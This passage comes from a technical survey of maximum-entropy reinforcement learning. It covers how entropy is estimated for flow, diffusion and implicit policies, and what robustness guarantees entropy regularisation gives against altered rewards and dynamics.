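They also do not offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing two critics across the whole action space is unrealistic when actions have many components. They warn that adapting the entropy may lose some of the benefits of entropy. On Hopper, SAC-AdaEnt had an average return about 6% lower than ordinary soft actor-critic, and its results varied about three times as much between runs.

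## Computing the entropy of a policy that can only be sampled

Experiments that switch entropy on or off rely on the agent being able to compute it. This is easy for a Gaussian policy but hard for an expressive one, because entropy depends on the density of each action. The features that make a sampler flexible, such as thousands of noise inputs or a long chain of denoising steps, also give it more ways to produce the same action, which makes that action's density harder to compute.

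An entropy bonus requires only the gradient of the entropy, so a constant error in the estimate does no harm. The maximum-entropy objective is more demanding when the policy is implicit, because its critic counts future entropy and therefore needs the value of the entropy as well. A procedure that adjusts $\beta$ to hold entropy at a target also needs this value.

### Exact densities

The flow policy is the easy case, because its density is exact. Tang and Agrawal estimate its entropy from samples, and the average has two equivalent forms:

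$$\mathcal{H}_\theta(s) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[-\log\pi_\theta(f_\theta(s,\varepsilon)|s)\big] = \mathcal{H}(\rho_0) + \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\sum_i\log|\det J_i|\Big].$$

The average is unbiased for any number of samples, and the agent can differentiate it directly because the noise distribution does not depend on $\theta$. The second form follows from the density formula for flows. It separates the fixed entropy of the noise, $\mathcal{H}(\rho_0)$, from the stretching that the layers add, and its estimates can have much lower variance. For example, with eight action components, normal noise and a flow that stretches every region equally, a one-sample estimate in the first form has a standard deviation of 2, while the second form gives the exact entropy.

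A policy that carries noise to an action along a continuous path also has an exact density in principle. Let time run from $t=1$ (noise) to $t=0$ (action), and let $v$ be the velocity of the partly formed action $a_t$. Then

$$\log\pi(a_0|s) = \log\rho_0(a_1) + \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot v(s,a_t,t)\,dt .$$

The divergence $\nabla\cdot v$ measures how fast neighbouring paths separate as $t$ increases. It equals the trace of the Jacobian of $v$, so computing it directly takes one backward pass through the network per action component, at each of many points along the path.

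Dong, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Mean Flow Policy Optimization*, reduce this computation in two ways. They estimate the trace from random vectors $e$ with mean zero and identity covariance, since $e^\top J e$ averages to the trace of $J$. For example, if $J$ has rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the vector $(1,1)$ gives 3 and $(1,-1)$ gives −1, and their average is the trace, 1. They also train a second network to predict the average divergence over a stretch of the path, so that the agent doesn't have to integrate step by step. The result estimates the true entropy, but its accuracy depends on how well the second network is trained.

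Other estimates require more computation or are rougher. According to Thilges and colleagues, MaxEntDP's numerical integration generates 500 actions per state and evaluates $Q$ for each. They also describe DACER, which fits a mixture of Gaussians to sampled actions and uses the mixture's entropy to decide how much noise to add.

### Estimating the density with a classifier

Tang and Agrawal's blackbox policy has no usable density, so they estimate one by training a classifier to tell the policy's actions from uniformly random ones. The classifier outputs a number $c_\psi(s,a)$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns it into the probability that the action came from the policy. Training minimises

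$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[-\log\sigma(c_\psi(s,a))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim U}\big[-\log(1-\sigma(c_\psi(s,a)))\big],$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution over the action space. If the space has volume $|\mathcal{A}|$, the uniform density is $1/|\mathcal{A}|$. A classifier that can represent any function can choose the best output separately for each action. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

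$$\frac{\sigma(c)}{1-\sigma(c)} = \pi_\theta(a|s)\,|\mathcal{A}|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c^*(s,a) = \log\pi_\theta(a|s) + \log|\mathcal{A}| .$$

Suppose actions range over $[-1,1]$ and the policy spreads them evenly over an interval of width 0.2. Its density there is 5 and the action space has volume 2, so the best output is $\log 10\approx2.30$. Subtracting this from $\log 2$ gives the correct entropy, −1.61. Tang and Agrawal estimate the entropy by the average of $-c$, which omits the constant $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ but has the same gradient.

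The gradient raises a subtler problem. When $\theta$ changes, the policy's actions change, and so does the density that the classifier is supposed to match. The trained classifier is a fixed function that does not show the second change. Tang and Agrawal prove that the agent can ignore it. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{H}_\theta(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s,\varepsilon)\,\nabla_a\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big|_{a=f_\theta(s,\varepsilon)}\big].$$

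The first term contains the change in the density function, and it vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big] = \int\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)\,da = \nabla_\theta\int\pi_\theta(a|s)\,da = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

Only the second term remains. It depends on the slope of the log-density with respect to the action, which equals the slope of $c^*$ because the two differ by a constant. So if the classifier is perfect, the agent can follow the exact entropy gradient by freezing the classifier and moving actions in the direction that lowers $c$.

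The proof moves the gradient outside the integral, which is invalid if the density has a sharp edge that moves with $\theta$. For example, if $a=w\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ uniform on $[0,1]$, the entropy is $\log w$ and its gradient is $1/w$. But the density is flat between its edges, so a perfect classifier has zero slope there and gives an estimated gradient of zero. Gaussian noise generally avoids this problem.

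### Where the classifier fails

The theorem applies to a perfect classifier, and a real one may be far from perfect when actions have many components. Suppose a policy fills a tenth of the range in each of eight dimensions. Then only one uniform sample in $10^8$ lands in the region the policy uses. With 100 uniform samples per update, the classifier's training data would include one such sample about every million updates.

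Without these samples, the classifier can separate the two groups almost perfectly even if it hasn't learned how the density varies inside the policy's region, which is all the entropy gradient depends on. Large errors in its output also barely raise the loss. In this example, the correct output averages $\log 10^8\approx18.4$. If the classifier output 10 throughout the region instead, the entropy estimate would be off by 8.4, but the loss would rise by less than 0.00005.

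With two action components, one uniform sample in 100 lands in the corresponding region, so the method is more plausible for Tang and Agrawal's ball-pushing task than for their eight-motor robot. In high dimensions, the classifier's task would be more informative if it compared the policy's actions with samples from a fitted Gaussian, whose density the agent knows, instead of uniform samples.

Another weakness is in the published pseudocode. The loss calls for actions from the current policy, but the pseudocode takes them from the replay buffer, which holds actions chosen by many past policies. If those actions have density $\mu(a|s)$, the best classifier learns $\log\mu$ instead of $\log\pi_\theta$, and the update raises

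$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[\log\mu(a|s)] = \mathcal{H}_\theta(s) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\mu).$$

The additional term rewards the policy for moving away from its past behaviour. This may encourage exploration, but it is not entropy regularisation. Suppose the stored actions follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the current policy is a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The true entropy gradient is 0 for the mean and 2 for the standard deviation. A perfect classifier trained on the stored actions gives a gradient of 0.5 for both, so it pushes the mean further from 0 and widens the policy only a quarter as strongly as the true gradient would.

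The error grows as the policy narrows. At a standard deviation of 0.05, the true gradient is 20, while the classifier gives 0.05. The bonus would therefore do little to stop a policy from collapsing until the buffer held enough actions from the narrower policy. The agent can fix this by drawing new actions from the current policy at the stored states.

Dropout causes a different difficulty, because a policy whose only randomness comes from switching units on and off has finitely many possible actions in each state. Such a policy has no density, so its continuous entropy is minus infinity and the classifier's best output at those actions is infinite. Tang and Agrawal's default policy avoids this because its weights also contain Gaussian noise. But when that noise is small, the density consists of narrow spikes, which are hard for a classifier to learn.

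Tang and Agrawal do not compare the classifier's estimate with a known entropy. Their standard locomotion experiments don't test the estimate either, because they use $\beta=0$. When they varied $\beta$ for the blackbox policy, performance did not consistently improve or worsen. The classifier theorem is correct for smooth densities, but they provide little evidence that the method works on a robot with many joints.

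### Semi-implicit policies

Later researchers mostly changed the sampler so that part of its density stays known. In *Implicit Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and Zhou (2020) use a semi-implicit policy. A network takes the state and random noise $\xi$ and outputs the mean and standard deviations of a Gaussian, from which the policy draws the action. The policy is therefore a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians, whose overall density is unknown even though each component's density has a formula.

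The agent can approximate the overall density by averaging over a few components. Let $\xi_0$ be the noise that produced the action $a$, and let $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_L$ be new draws. Yue and colleagues show that

$$B_L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\pi_\theta(a|s,\xi_\ell)\Big] \;\le\; \mathcal{H}_\theta(s),$$

and that $B_L$ rises towards the true entropy as $L$ grows. It starts too low because the average includes the component that produced the action, which usually gives that action an unusually high density.

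Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two narrow, well-separated peaks. The choice of peak adds $\log2\approx0.69$ to the entropy of a single peak. The bound includes none of this added entropy with $L=0$, 0.35 with one new draw, and 0.67 with 21, the number Yue and colleagues use. More complicated policies may need more draws. The sum is at least as large as its first term, so $B_L$ cannot exceed the average entropy of one component by more than $\log(L+1)$. With 21 draws this limit is 3.09, the entropy added by choosing among 22 separate peaks of equal size.

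The estimate takes a moderate amount of computation. Yue and colleagues sample 51 actions per state and use the same 21 new draws for all of them, which takes 72 passes through the policy network and 1,122 evaluations of a Gaussian density. They use the same estimate to adjust $\beta$ automatically, so an error in the bound also affects the weight on entropy.

### Counting only the final noise

A cheaper bound starts from an identity in information theory. If a policy draws a hidden variable $z$ and then an action $a$ that depends on it,

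$$\mathcal{H}(a) = \mathcal{H}(a|z) + I(a;z).$$

The first term is the average entropy of the action once $z$ is known. The second is the mutual information, which measures how much information the action carries about $z$. Mutual information is never negative, so $\mathcal{H}(a|z)$ is a lower bound on the entropy. This bound equals the semi-implicit bound with $L=0$.

*Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) uses this bound for a policy that produces an action in one step. Given the hidden noise, the action is Gaussian, so the parameter-dependent part of the bound is the average sum of log standard deviations. The agent can compute the bound without knowing the overall density or the mutual information.

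Liu, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization*, apply the same identity to policy updates. A flow model proposes an action $a_0$, and a second network adds a Gaussian correction. The agent trains the correction with PPO, which requires only the Gaussian's density, and then trains the flow model to reproduce the corrected actions. The entropy bonus applies only to the correction:

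$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta) \;\ge\; \mathcal{H}\big(p_\theta(a|a_0,s)\big).$$

This bound does not depend on how many peaks the policy has. If the added noise has standard deviation 0.1, the bound is −0.88 whether the flow model outputs one action or two distant ones, although the true entropy is −0.88 for one action and −0.19 for two. The bonus therefore does not directly reward the agent for keeping a second peak.

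It can still raise the true entropy. In Liu and colleagues' implementation, the amount of noise does not depend on $a_0$, and widening independent noise never lowers the entropy of the sum. If the average corrections stay the same, the policy therefore becomes more random. The flow model then learns the wider distribution, and the next update starts from there.

Liu and colleagues checked this in a navigation task with several goals. They estimated the true entropy at a state midway between the goals by fitting a mixture of Gaussians. The estimate and the bound followed similar trends during training, and a larger weight on the bound led to a higher estimated entropy. This is evidence that the bound works in practice, but it comes from one state in a simple task.

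The method takes less computation than differentiating through a whole flow. A thousand training epochs on a simulated four-legged robot took 4.7 minutes with PPO, 8.1 with eight flow steps and 9.3 with sixteen. Memory use rose by 2.5%.

### Bounds over a denoising path

Diffusion policies allow a bound that takes account of the whole path from noise to action. Let $a^K$ be pure noise and $a^0$ the finished action. The policy's denoising steps have known densities $\pi_\theta(a^{k-1}|a^k,s)$, but the density of $a^0$ alone requires an integral over every path that could lead to it. Sanokowski and colleagues compare the denoising path with a noising process $\nu$ that runs in the opposite direction. Written as a statement about one state's entropy, their bound is

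$$\mathcal{H}_\theta(s) \;\ge\; \mathcal{H}(\rho_0) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\nu(a^k|a^{k-1},s)}{\pi_\theta(a^{k-1}|a^k,s)}\Big].$$

The bound follows from the data-processing inequality, since the KL divergence between two distributions over complete paths is at least the KL divergence between the distributions of their end points. The bound is exact when the noising process matches the true distribution of the paths that led to each action. Otherwise, it falls short by the KL divergence between that distribution and $\nu$.

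Sanokowski and colleagues replace the usual entropy reward with the log-ratio at each denoising step, so the agent has to differentiate through only one step at a time. They warn that an update that improves the bound may not improve the original objective, because the gap between the two can also change.

The gap can be substantial with few denoising steps. Suppose a policy uses one step to map positive noise to a narrow peak at 1 and negative noise to a narrow peak at −1. The noise that produced an action near 1 then follows the positive half of a bell curve, which a Gaussian noising step cannot match exactly. The best Gaussian leaves a gap of about 0.19 nats, so the bound includes at most 0.51 of the 0.69 nats that the second peak adds.

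Dong and colleagues make a related criticism of DIME, which also maximises a lower bound on entropy. They argue that the bound becomes loose with few sampling steps, which can harm learning. A more accurate entropy term may therefore be another reason Sanokowski and colleagues obtained higher returns with more denoising steps.

Thilges and colleagues derive a bound in which the gap can close completely. Their sampler starts at zero and follows random Brownian motion, with a learned steering force $u$. A squashing function then maps the result into the action range. They choose this function so that the unsteered process produces uniformly distributed actions. For $m$ action components between −1 and 1, their bound simplifies to

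$$\mathcal{H}_\theta(s) \;\ge\; m\log2 \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\int_0^1\|u(X_\tau,s,\tau)\|^2\,d\tau\Big].$$

The first term is the entropy of a uniform policy, and the second is the energy the agent uses for steering. The bound is exact if the agent reaches its action distribution with as little energy as possible, and too low otherwise. Thilges and colleagues train the policy towards this least-energy solution, so the gap between the bound and the true entropy should shrink as the policy approaches the Boltzmann policy.

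The agent uses this bound only in the critic's target. The policy update follows the gradient of $Q$ and does not calculate entropy. On a simulated humanoid, one round of network updates took 1.11 seconds with 16 denoising steps and 1.12 with 128. Differentiating through the whole denoising chain instead took 11.4 seconds with 16 steps and 82.1 with 128.

When the critic uses a lower bound on the entropy, the bound's error accumulates in the soft values, which does not happen with a bonus. If the bound is below the true entropy by $g$ at every step, the soft values are too low by up to $\beta g/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\beta g$ at $\gamma=0.99$. A shortfall that is equal in every state affects the agent's behaviour only if the agent can change the episode's length. If the shortfall varies between states, the agent has an incentive to prefer states where the bound is accurate, even when their true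 entropy is no higher.

### Substitutes for entropy

Instead of estimating entropy, an agent can reward another measure of spread. In 2020, Zhou, Kuang and colleagues, in *Promoting Stochasticity for Expressive Policies via a Simple and Efficient Regularization Method*, proposed a regulariser that needs only samples. For $N$ sampled actions, its estimate is

$$\hat F = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[f(a_i) + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i} g(a_i,a_j)\Big].$$

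The function $g$ rewards distance between actions, and $f$ adjusts for where they lie. The choice of $f$ matters because rewarding distance alone favours extreme actions. On $[-1,1]$, two independent actions are on average 0.67 apart if drawn uniformly, but 1 apart if each is equally likely to be −1 or 1. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded distance alone, actions gathered near the boundaries.

They therefore choose $f$ and $g$ so that $F$ measures closeness to the uniform distribution. Apart from a constant,

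$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(\|a-a'\|^2)\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(\|a-b\|^2)\big],$$

where $a$ and $a'$ come from the policy, $b$ is uniform, and $\varphi$ is an increasing function such as $\varphi(z)=z^{0.25}$. This quantity is highest for the uniform policy, and a large enough coefficient brings the optimal policy as close to uniform as desired.

If $\varphi(z)=z^\kappa$ with $\kappa$ below 0.5 and $Q$ has a bounded slope, the optimal policy is never deterministic. Moving two actions a small distance $x$ apart increases the spread term in proportion to $x^{2\kappa}$, while the loss in $Q$ is at most proportional to $x$, so the gain exceeds the loss when $x$ is small enough. Entropy similarly protects against collapse to a single action.

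Unlike entropy, the regulariser depends on where actions lie. Zhou and colleagues compare a uniform distribution over $[0,1]$ with one over ten intervals of width 0.1 spread across $[0,10]$. Both have entropy zero, but the second explores a much wider range. The regulariser also works for a policy with finitely many possible actions, such as one whose only randomness is dropout. Increasing $N$ from 2 to 32 adds little time.

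The paper's algorithm uses a simplified entropy estimate that measures each action component separately and adds the results. This reduces the variance of the estimate but ignores correlations between components, which an expressive policy is supposed to represent. For example, a policy that always gives two motors the same command, drawn uniformly from the range, gets the highest possible estimate even though it uses only one of the two degrees of freedom.

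PolicyFlow's Brownian regulariser is another substitute. Brownian spreading has the same effect on the density as moving each particle with velocity $-\nabla\log p_t(x)$, away from crowded regions. Yang and colleagues estimate this velocity from the flow's own reference velocity $\hat v_t$ and penalise the new velocity $v_t$ for departing from it:

$$-\,w_b\,\big\|(1-t)\,v_t(x) - \big(x - t\,\hat v_t(x)\big)\big\|^2 .$$

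In PolicyFlow, time runs from noise at $t=0$ to the action at $t=1$, and $w_b$ is the weight. The penalty requires neither a density nor integration along the path.

Yang and colleagues point out that this derivation is not exact, because the formula linking velocity to density assumes a training method they do not use. At the start of each update $v_t$ equals $\hat v_t$, so the expression inside the penalty's norm reduces to $v_t(x)-x$. The penalty therefore pulls the velocity at each point towards $x$, which is a steady outward flow. Followed to the end, this flow would multiply every noise value by $e\approx2.72$ and produce one broad Gaussian with that standard deviation. The penalty would even narrow a policy that was already wider than this Gaussian.

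The regulariser therefore pulls the policy towards a particular broad distribution, and it raises entropy only when the policy is narrower than that distribution. PolicyFlow reached six goals, which shows that this pull can preserve varied routes. PolicyFlow's other entropy term, for the Gaussian noise in its final action, is a true lower bound of the kind that Liu and colleagues use.

### Comparing policies with different entropy terms

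The table shows which quantity each method increases, and how much that quantity grows when a policy with one narrow peak gains a second, equal peak. The true entropy grows by 0.69.

| Method | What it raises | Credit for a second peak |
|---|---|---|
| Exact flow density | True entropy | 0.69 |
| Divergence along a continuous path | True entropy, if the estimate is accurate | 0.69 |
| Classifier, trained on current actions | True entropy, if the classifier is accurate | 0.69 |
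| Classifier, trained on replayed actions | A substitute | Depends on past actions |
| Semi-implicit bound, 21 new draws | A lower bound | 0.67 |
| Denoising-path bound, one step | A lower bound | At most 0.51 |
| Steering-energy bound | A lower bound | Up to 0.69 |
| Entropy of the final noise | A lower bound | 0 |
| Distance between samples | A substitute | Depends on where the peaks are |
| Brownian regulariser | A substitute | Not measured in units of entropy |

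These differences can distort a comparison between policy classes. The entropy term normally counts all of a Gaussian policy's entropy, but only part of an expressive policy's entropy if the bound is loose. If both use the same $\beta$, the expressive policy has less incentive to stay random. An experimenter might then conclude that expressive policies lose their extra peaks in training, even though the entropy term never rewarded those peaks.

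Automatic tuning reverses the bias because it raises $\beta$ until the measured entropy reaches a target. If the bound is 0.69 below the policy's true entropy, that entropy ends up 0.69 above the target. The expressive policy may then explore more than the Gaussian simply because the bound is loose, and the experimenter might attribute the extra exploration to the policy's shape.

Tuning $\beta$ separately for each policy helps but makes the results harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues gave their diffusion policy a smaller entropy weight than the Gaussian on seven of eight robotics tasks, by a factor of eight in one case. Neither the coefficients nor the entropy terms are comparable across the two policies, so the settings do not show which policy was more random.

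The problem is worst when one policy has no entropy term. Yue and colleagues tested a fully implicit policy without entropy regularisation because they could not calculate its density. It performed worse than their semi-implicit, Gaussian and deterministic policies, but the comparison does not show whether the shape of its distribution or the missing entropy term was responsible. A fairer test would estimate every policy's entropy in the same states with the same independent method, as Liu and colleagues did for one state, and adjust the entropy coefficients until the estimates match.

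## What theory guarantees about robustness

Eysenbach and Levine show that if an adversary can alter the rewards within certain limits, the lowest return a policy can receive depends only on its ordinary return and its entropy, which makes entropy worth measuring. They also give a weaker result for altered dynamics. Later work has changed what both results mean in practice.

### The worst reward in a set

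Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, consider an adversary who picks any policy $q$ and adds $-\beta\log q(a|s)$ to the reward for each action. (They set $\beta=1$.) This raises the reward slightly for actions that $q$ makes likely and a great deal for actions that it makes unlikely. The robust set contains every reward that the adversary can produce in this way:

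$$R = \big\{\, r(s,a) - \beta\log q(a|s) \;:\; q \text{ is a policy} \,\big\}.$$

In a single state, a policy $\pi$ then has expected reward

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \beta\log q] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the adversary does best by choosing $q=\pi$, which makes the last term zero. This leaves the expected reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy, and summing this along the trajectory gives the maximum-entropy objective. The equality holds for every policy, so the policy that maximises the objective also has the highest worst-case return.

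Their example is a bandit with two arms that pay 2 and 1. With $\beta=1$, the best policy chooses the first arm with probability 0.731 and the second with probability 0.269. The adversary's worst rewards for this policy are

$$2 - \log 0.731 = 2.313, \qquad 1 - \log 0.269 = 2.313 .$$

The two arms end up equally good because the agent would otherwise gain by choosing the better one more often. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, call this the indifference condition, a standard property of equilibria in game theory.

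But this "worst case" has a higher reward than the original on both arms. With a finite number of actions, $-\log q$ is never negative, so the adversary can only raise rewards, and the original reward is not in the set. The guaranteed return of 2.313 is higher than the 1.731 that the policy gets on the original rewards, so the guarantee offers no protection if an arm's reward falls. With continuous actions, the density $q$ can exceed 1 and rewards can fall, but whether they do depends on the units of the action.

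The later paper by Eysenbach and Levine describes the set of altered rewards by a limit $\epsilon$ on how far the altered reward can fall below the original. They state in a theorem that the worst-case return equals the maximum-entropy objective for some positive $\epsilon$, but the two are equal only when $\epsilon=0$. A positive $\epsilon$ lowers the worst-case return by exactly $\epsilon$ and doesn't change which policy is best.

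### Guarding against losses

Two changes turn the result into a guarantee against losses. Brekelmans and colleagues replace the entropy with the negative KL divergence from the policy to a uniform one. With $A$ actions, this only subtracts the constant $\beta\log A$ from the objective, but it brings the original reward into the set. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the same normalisation and keep an explicit budget $\epsilon$ for the adversary. In a single state, the altered reward $\tilde r$ must satisfy

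$$\beta\log\Big(\frac1A\sum_a \exp\big((r(a)-\tilde r(a))/\beta\big)\Big) \le \epsilon ,$$

and the policy's worst-case return is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \beta\big(\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\log A\big) - \epsilon .$$

The adversary achieves this with the reward $r(a)-\beta\log(A\,\pi(a))-\epsilon$, which cuts the actions that the policy takes more often than a uniform policy would. (The summary table by Ashlag and colleagues omits the $\log A$ from this reward, although their formula for the return needs it.)

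In the bandit, a budget of zero now gives a worst-case reward of 1.620 on both arms, so the first arm's reward falls by 0.380 and the second's rises by 0.620. A budget of 0.5 lowers both worst-case rewards to 1.120. The table compares three policies at $\beta=1$.

| Probability of the first arm | Return on original rewards | Worst case, original set | Worst case, normalised set, $\epsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
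| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.731 | 1.73 | 2.31 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.19 | 1.00 |

The maximum-entropy policy earns 0.27 less ordinary return than always choosing the first arm, but its worst case is 0.31 better. This advantage depends on the adversary being able to raise one reward while cutting the other. The adversary hurts the deterministic policy most by cutting the first arm's reward by 1.19 and enormously raising the reward of the second arm, which the policy never uses. If the adversary could only cut rewards, it could take at most 0.83 from the first arm. The deterministic policy would then earn at least 1.17 and the maximum-entropy policy at least 1.12. The theorem also covers adversaries that only cut rewards, but a random policy doesn't necessarily handle them better than a deterministic one.

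The budget also protects against less than it appears to. In the bandit, the adversary uses the whole 0.5 to lower both arms' rewards equally, which no policy can avoid and which gives the agent no reason to act differently. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The usual robust sets contain whole families of rewards that differ only in this way. Liu, Summa and colleagues keep one reward from each family and prove that this leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged if $\Phi$ is zero at the start. A large robust set may therefore contain few goals that call for different behaviour.

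Normalising the robust set reverses the effect of the entropy coefficient on its size. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine found that a larger coefficient shrinks the original set, which would mean that more regularisation gives less robustness. The original set shrinks because an adversary that raises both arms equally must raise them by at least $\beta\log2$, and that minimum grows with $\beta$. The normalised set grows with $\beta$ instead. With a budget of 0.5 and the second arm unchanged, the adversary can cut the first arm by 0.5 when $\beta$ is close to zero, by 0.83 at $\beta=1$, and by almost 1 when $\beta$ is very large. Ashlag and colleagues prove the same pattern for a related regulariser. As the coefficient grows, the constraint on the adversary changes from a limit on the largest single loss to a limit on only the average loss. A larger set is not automatically better, because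 the guaranteed return falls as the set grows.

These results favour the full objective over the entropy bonus, because the worst-case return includes the entropy of later states. The equality holds for any policy, so an agent trained with the bonus still has a guarantee, but generally not the highest one. In the two-door example, however, normalisation removes the difference between the two methods.

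### Altered dynamics

The second theorem by Eysenbach and Levine covers changes to the dynamics. It applies to episodes of $T$ steps with positive rewards, and it requires training on a different, "pessimistic" reward:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \frac1T\log r(s,a) + \mathcal{H}[s'|s,a] .$$

The logarithm gives low rewards a large effect, since a fall from 1 to 0.1 reduces the logarithm as much as a fall from 10 to 1. The second term, the entropy of the next state, encourages the agent to use transitions that are already noisy, which are harder for an adversary to exploit. If the noise is the same everywhere, this term is constant and the agent can ignore it. Otherwise the agent needs a good model of the dynamics to compute it.

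The proof converts altered dynamics into altered rewards. If the probability of a transition changes from $p$ to $\tilde p$, the return under the new dynamics equals an average over the old trajectories, weighted by the ratios $\tilde p/p$. Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound in which $\log\tilde p-\log p$ acts as an extra reward at each step. The argument for altered rewards then applies to the action and the next state together, and their joint entropy is the sum of the policy's entropy and the dynamics' entropy. The resulting bound is

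$$\min_{\tilde p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\ge\; T\exp\big(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;\,p,\bar r) - \epsilon\big),$$

where $J_{\text{MaxEnt}}$ uses the original dynamics, the pessimistic reward and $\beta=1$. The adversary can choose any dynamics for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\log\iint\frac{p(s'|s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'|s_t,a)}\,da\,ds'\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

The published theorem omits the $-\epsilon$ from the bound, but a small example shows that it is needed. In a one-step problem with a constant reward of 1, two equally likely actions and two equally likely next states, the policy and the dynamics each have entropy $\log 2$. The published bound therefore guarantees a return of 4, although the return is 1 whatever the dynamics. Even the unaltered dynamics use up a budget $\epsilon$ of $\log 4$ here, and subtracting it gives the correct value of 1. Ashlag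 and colleagues include the budget in their own bound for altered dynamics.

The guarantee requires strong regularisation because of the factor $1/T$. Multiplying the objective by $T$ gives entropy a weight of $T$ relative to the logarithm of the reward. Suppose that, at one step of a 100-step episode, one of two actions doubles the step's reward and has no other consequences. The agent would choose that action only 50.2% of the time. Eysenbach and Levine therefore stress that robustness appears only at relatively large entropy coefficients.

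They also warn that a maximum-entropy policy is not robust with respect to the reward it was trained on. Training on an ordinary reward $r$ gives a robustness guarantee for a different reward, which is proportional to $\exp(T\,r)$ if the noise is constant. With $T = 100$ steps, raising the training reward from 1.0 to 1.1 makes this other reward about 22,000 times larger. The guarantee therefore applies to a task that the designer probably does not care about.

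### Policy entropy and the size of the set

For tasks with finitely many actions, Eysenbach and Levine prove that $\epsilon$ is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy. They conclude that a larger entropy coefficient enlarges the robust set. But $\epsilon$ doesn't directly measure how far the dynamics can change, because the unaltered dynamics already account for part of it.

Their own worked example illustrates the difficulty. States and actions range from −10 to 10, and the next state has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The adversary shifts the next state by $b$ and increases the standard deviation to $\sqrt2$. This is allowed if

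$$\tfrac12 b^2 + 4.6 \le \epsilon/T .$$

The printed constant is about 5.6, but the integral gives 4.6. The most random policy possible has entropy $\log 20\approx3.0$ per step, which is below 4.6. The lower bound on $\epsilon$ is therefore too small to guarantee that the set includes any shift of this kind, however random the policy is.

When the budget is fixed and the average log-reward stays the same, each additional nat of policy entropy over the episode multiplies the guaranteed return by $e\approx2.7$. The adversary does the most damage when it knows which action is coming, and a random policy makes the action harder to predict.

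The set also excludes some ordinary disturbances. In the worked example, an adversary that shifted the next state without adding noise would need an infinite budget, so the guarantee does not cover a steady wind unless the wind also makes the motion less predictable. The theorem assumes that the dynamics have finite entropy, which rules out a simulator with continuous states and deterministic physics. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set differs from those that robust control normally uses, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over the standard sets.

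The argument for robustness to action noise, one kind of change in dynamics, is more direct. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) combines the maximum-entropy objective with penalties for failure in tasks where the agent must avoid certain states. Fewer actions are safe near a cliff, for example, so the agent can collect less entropy there and learns to keep its distance. The paper reports that the resulting policies stay safe under stronger action noise than in training. This mechanism needs the full maximum-entropy objective because it relies on credit for future entropy.

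### Local and global adversaries

A policy can choose its actions very randomly and still spend most of its time in a few places. Ashlag and colleagues therefore study state entropy, the entropy of the distribution $d(s)$ over the states that a policy visits. In a task with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the worst rewards under the two regularisers are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{policy entropy:}\quad & r(s,a) - \beta\log\big(A\,\pi(a|s)\big) - \epsilon\\
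\text{state entropy:}\quad & r^\pi(s) - \beta\log\big(S\,d(s)\big) - \epsilon,
\end{aligned}$$

where $r^\pi(s)$ is the policy's average reward in state $s$. The adversary in the first case needs to know only the action probabilities in the current state, so Ashlag and colleagues call it locally informed. The adversary in the second case is globally informed, because it uses the policy's pattern of visits across the whole task.

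Suppose a policy chooses evenly among its actions in each of ten states but spends half its time in one of them. Its policy entropy is as high as possible, so the local adversary can at most subtract $\epsilon$ from every reward. The global adversary can also cut the reward in the busy state by $\beta\log5\approx1.61\beta$. To limit that loss, the agent has to visit other states more often. This is closer to the usual idea that a robust agent keeps several routes open.

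State entropy also gives a guarantee against altered dynamics. If $\tilde P$ stands for the altered dynamics and rewards are positive, the bound is

$$\min_{\tilde P}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}[r] \ge \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\log r] + \beta(\mathcal{H}(d)-\log S)-\epsilon\big),$$

where the expectation and $d$ on the right use the original dynamics. The budget here limits how far the altered dynamics can reduce the time that the policy spends in each state. For a policy that visits all states equally, the guaranteed reward is the geometric mean of its rewards times $e^{-\epsilon}$.

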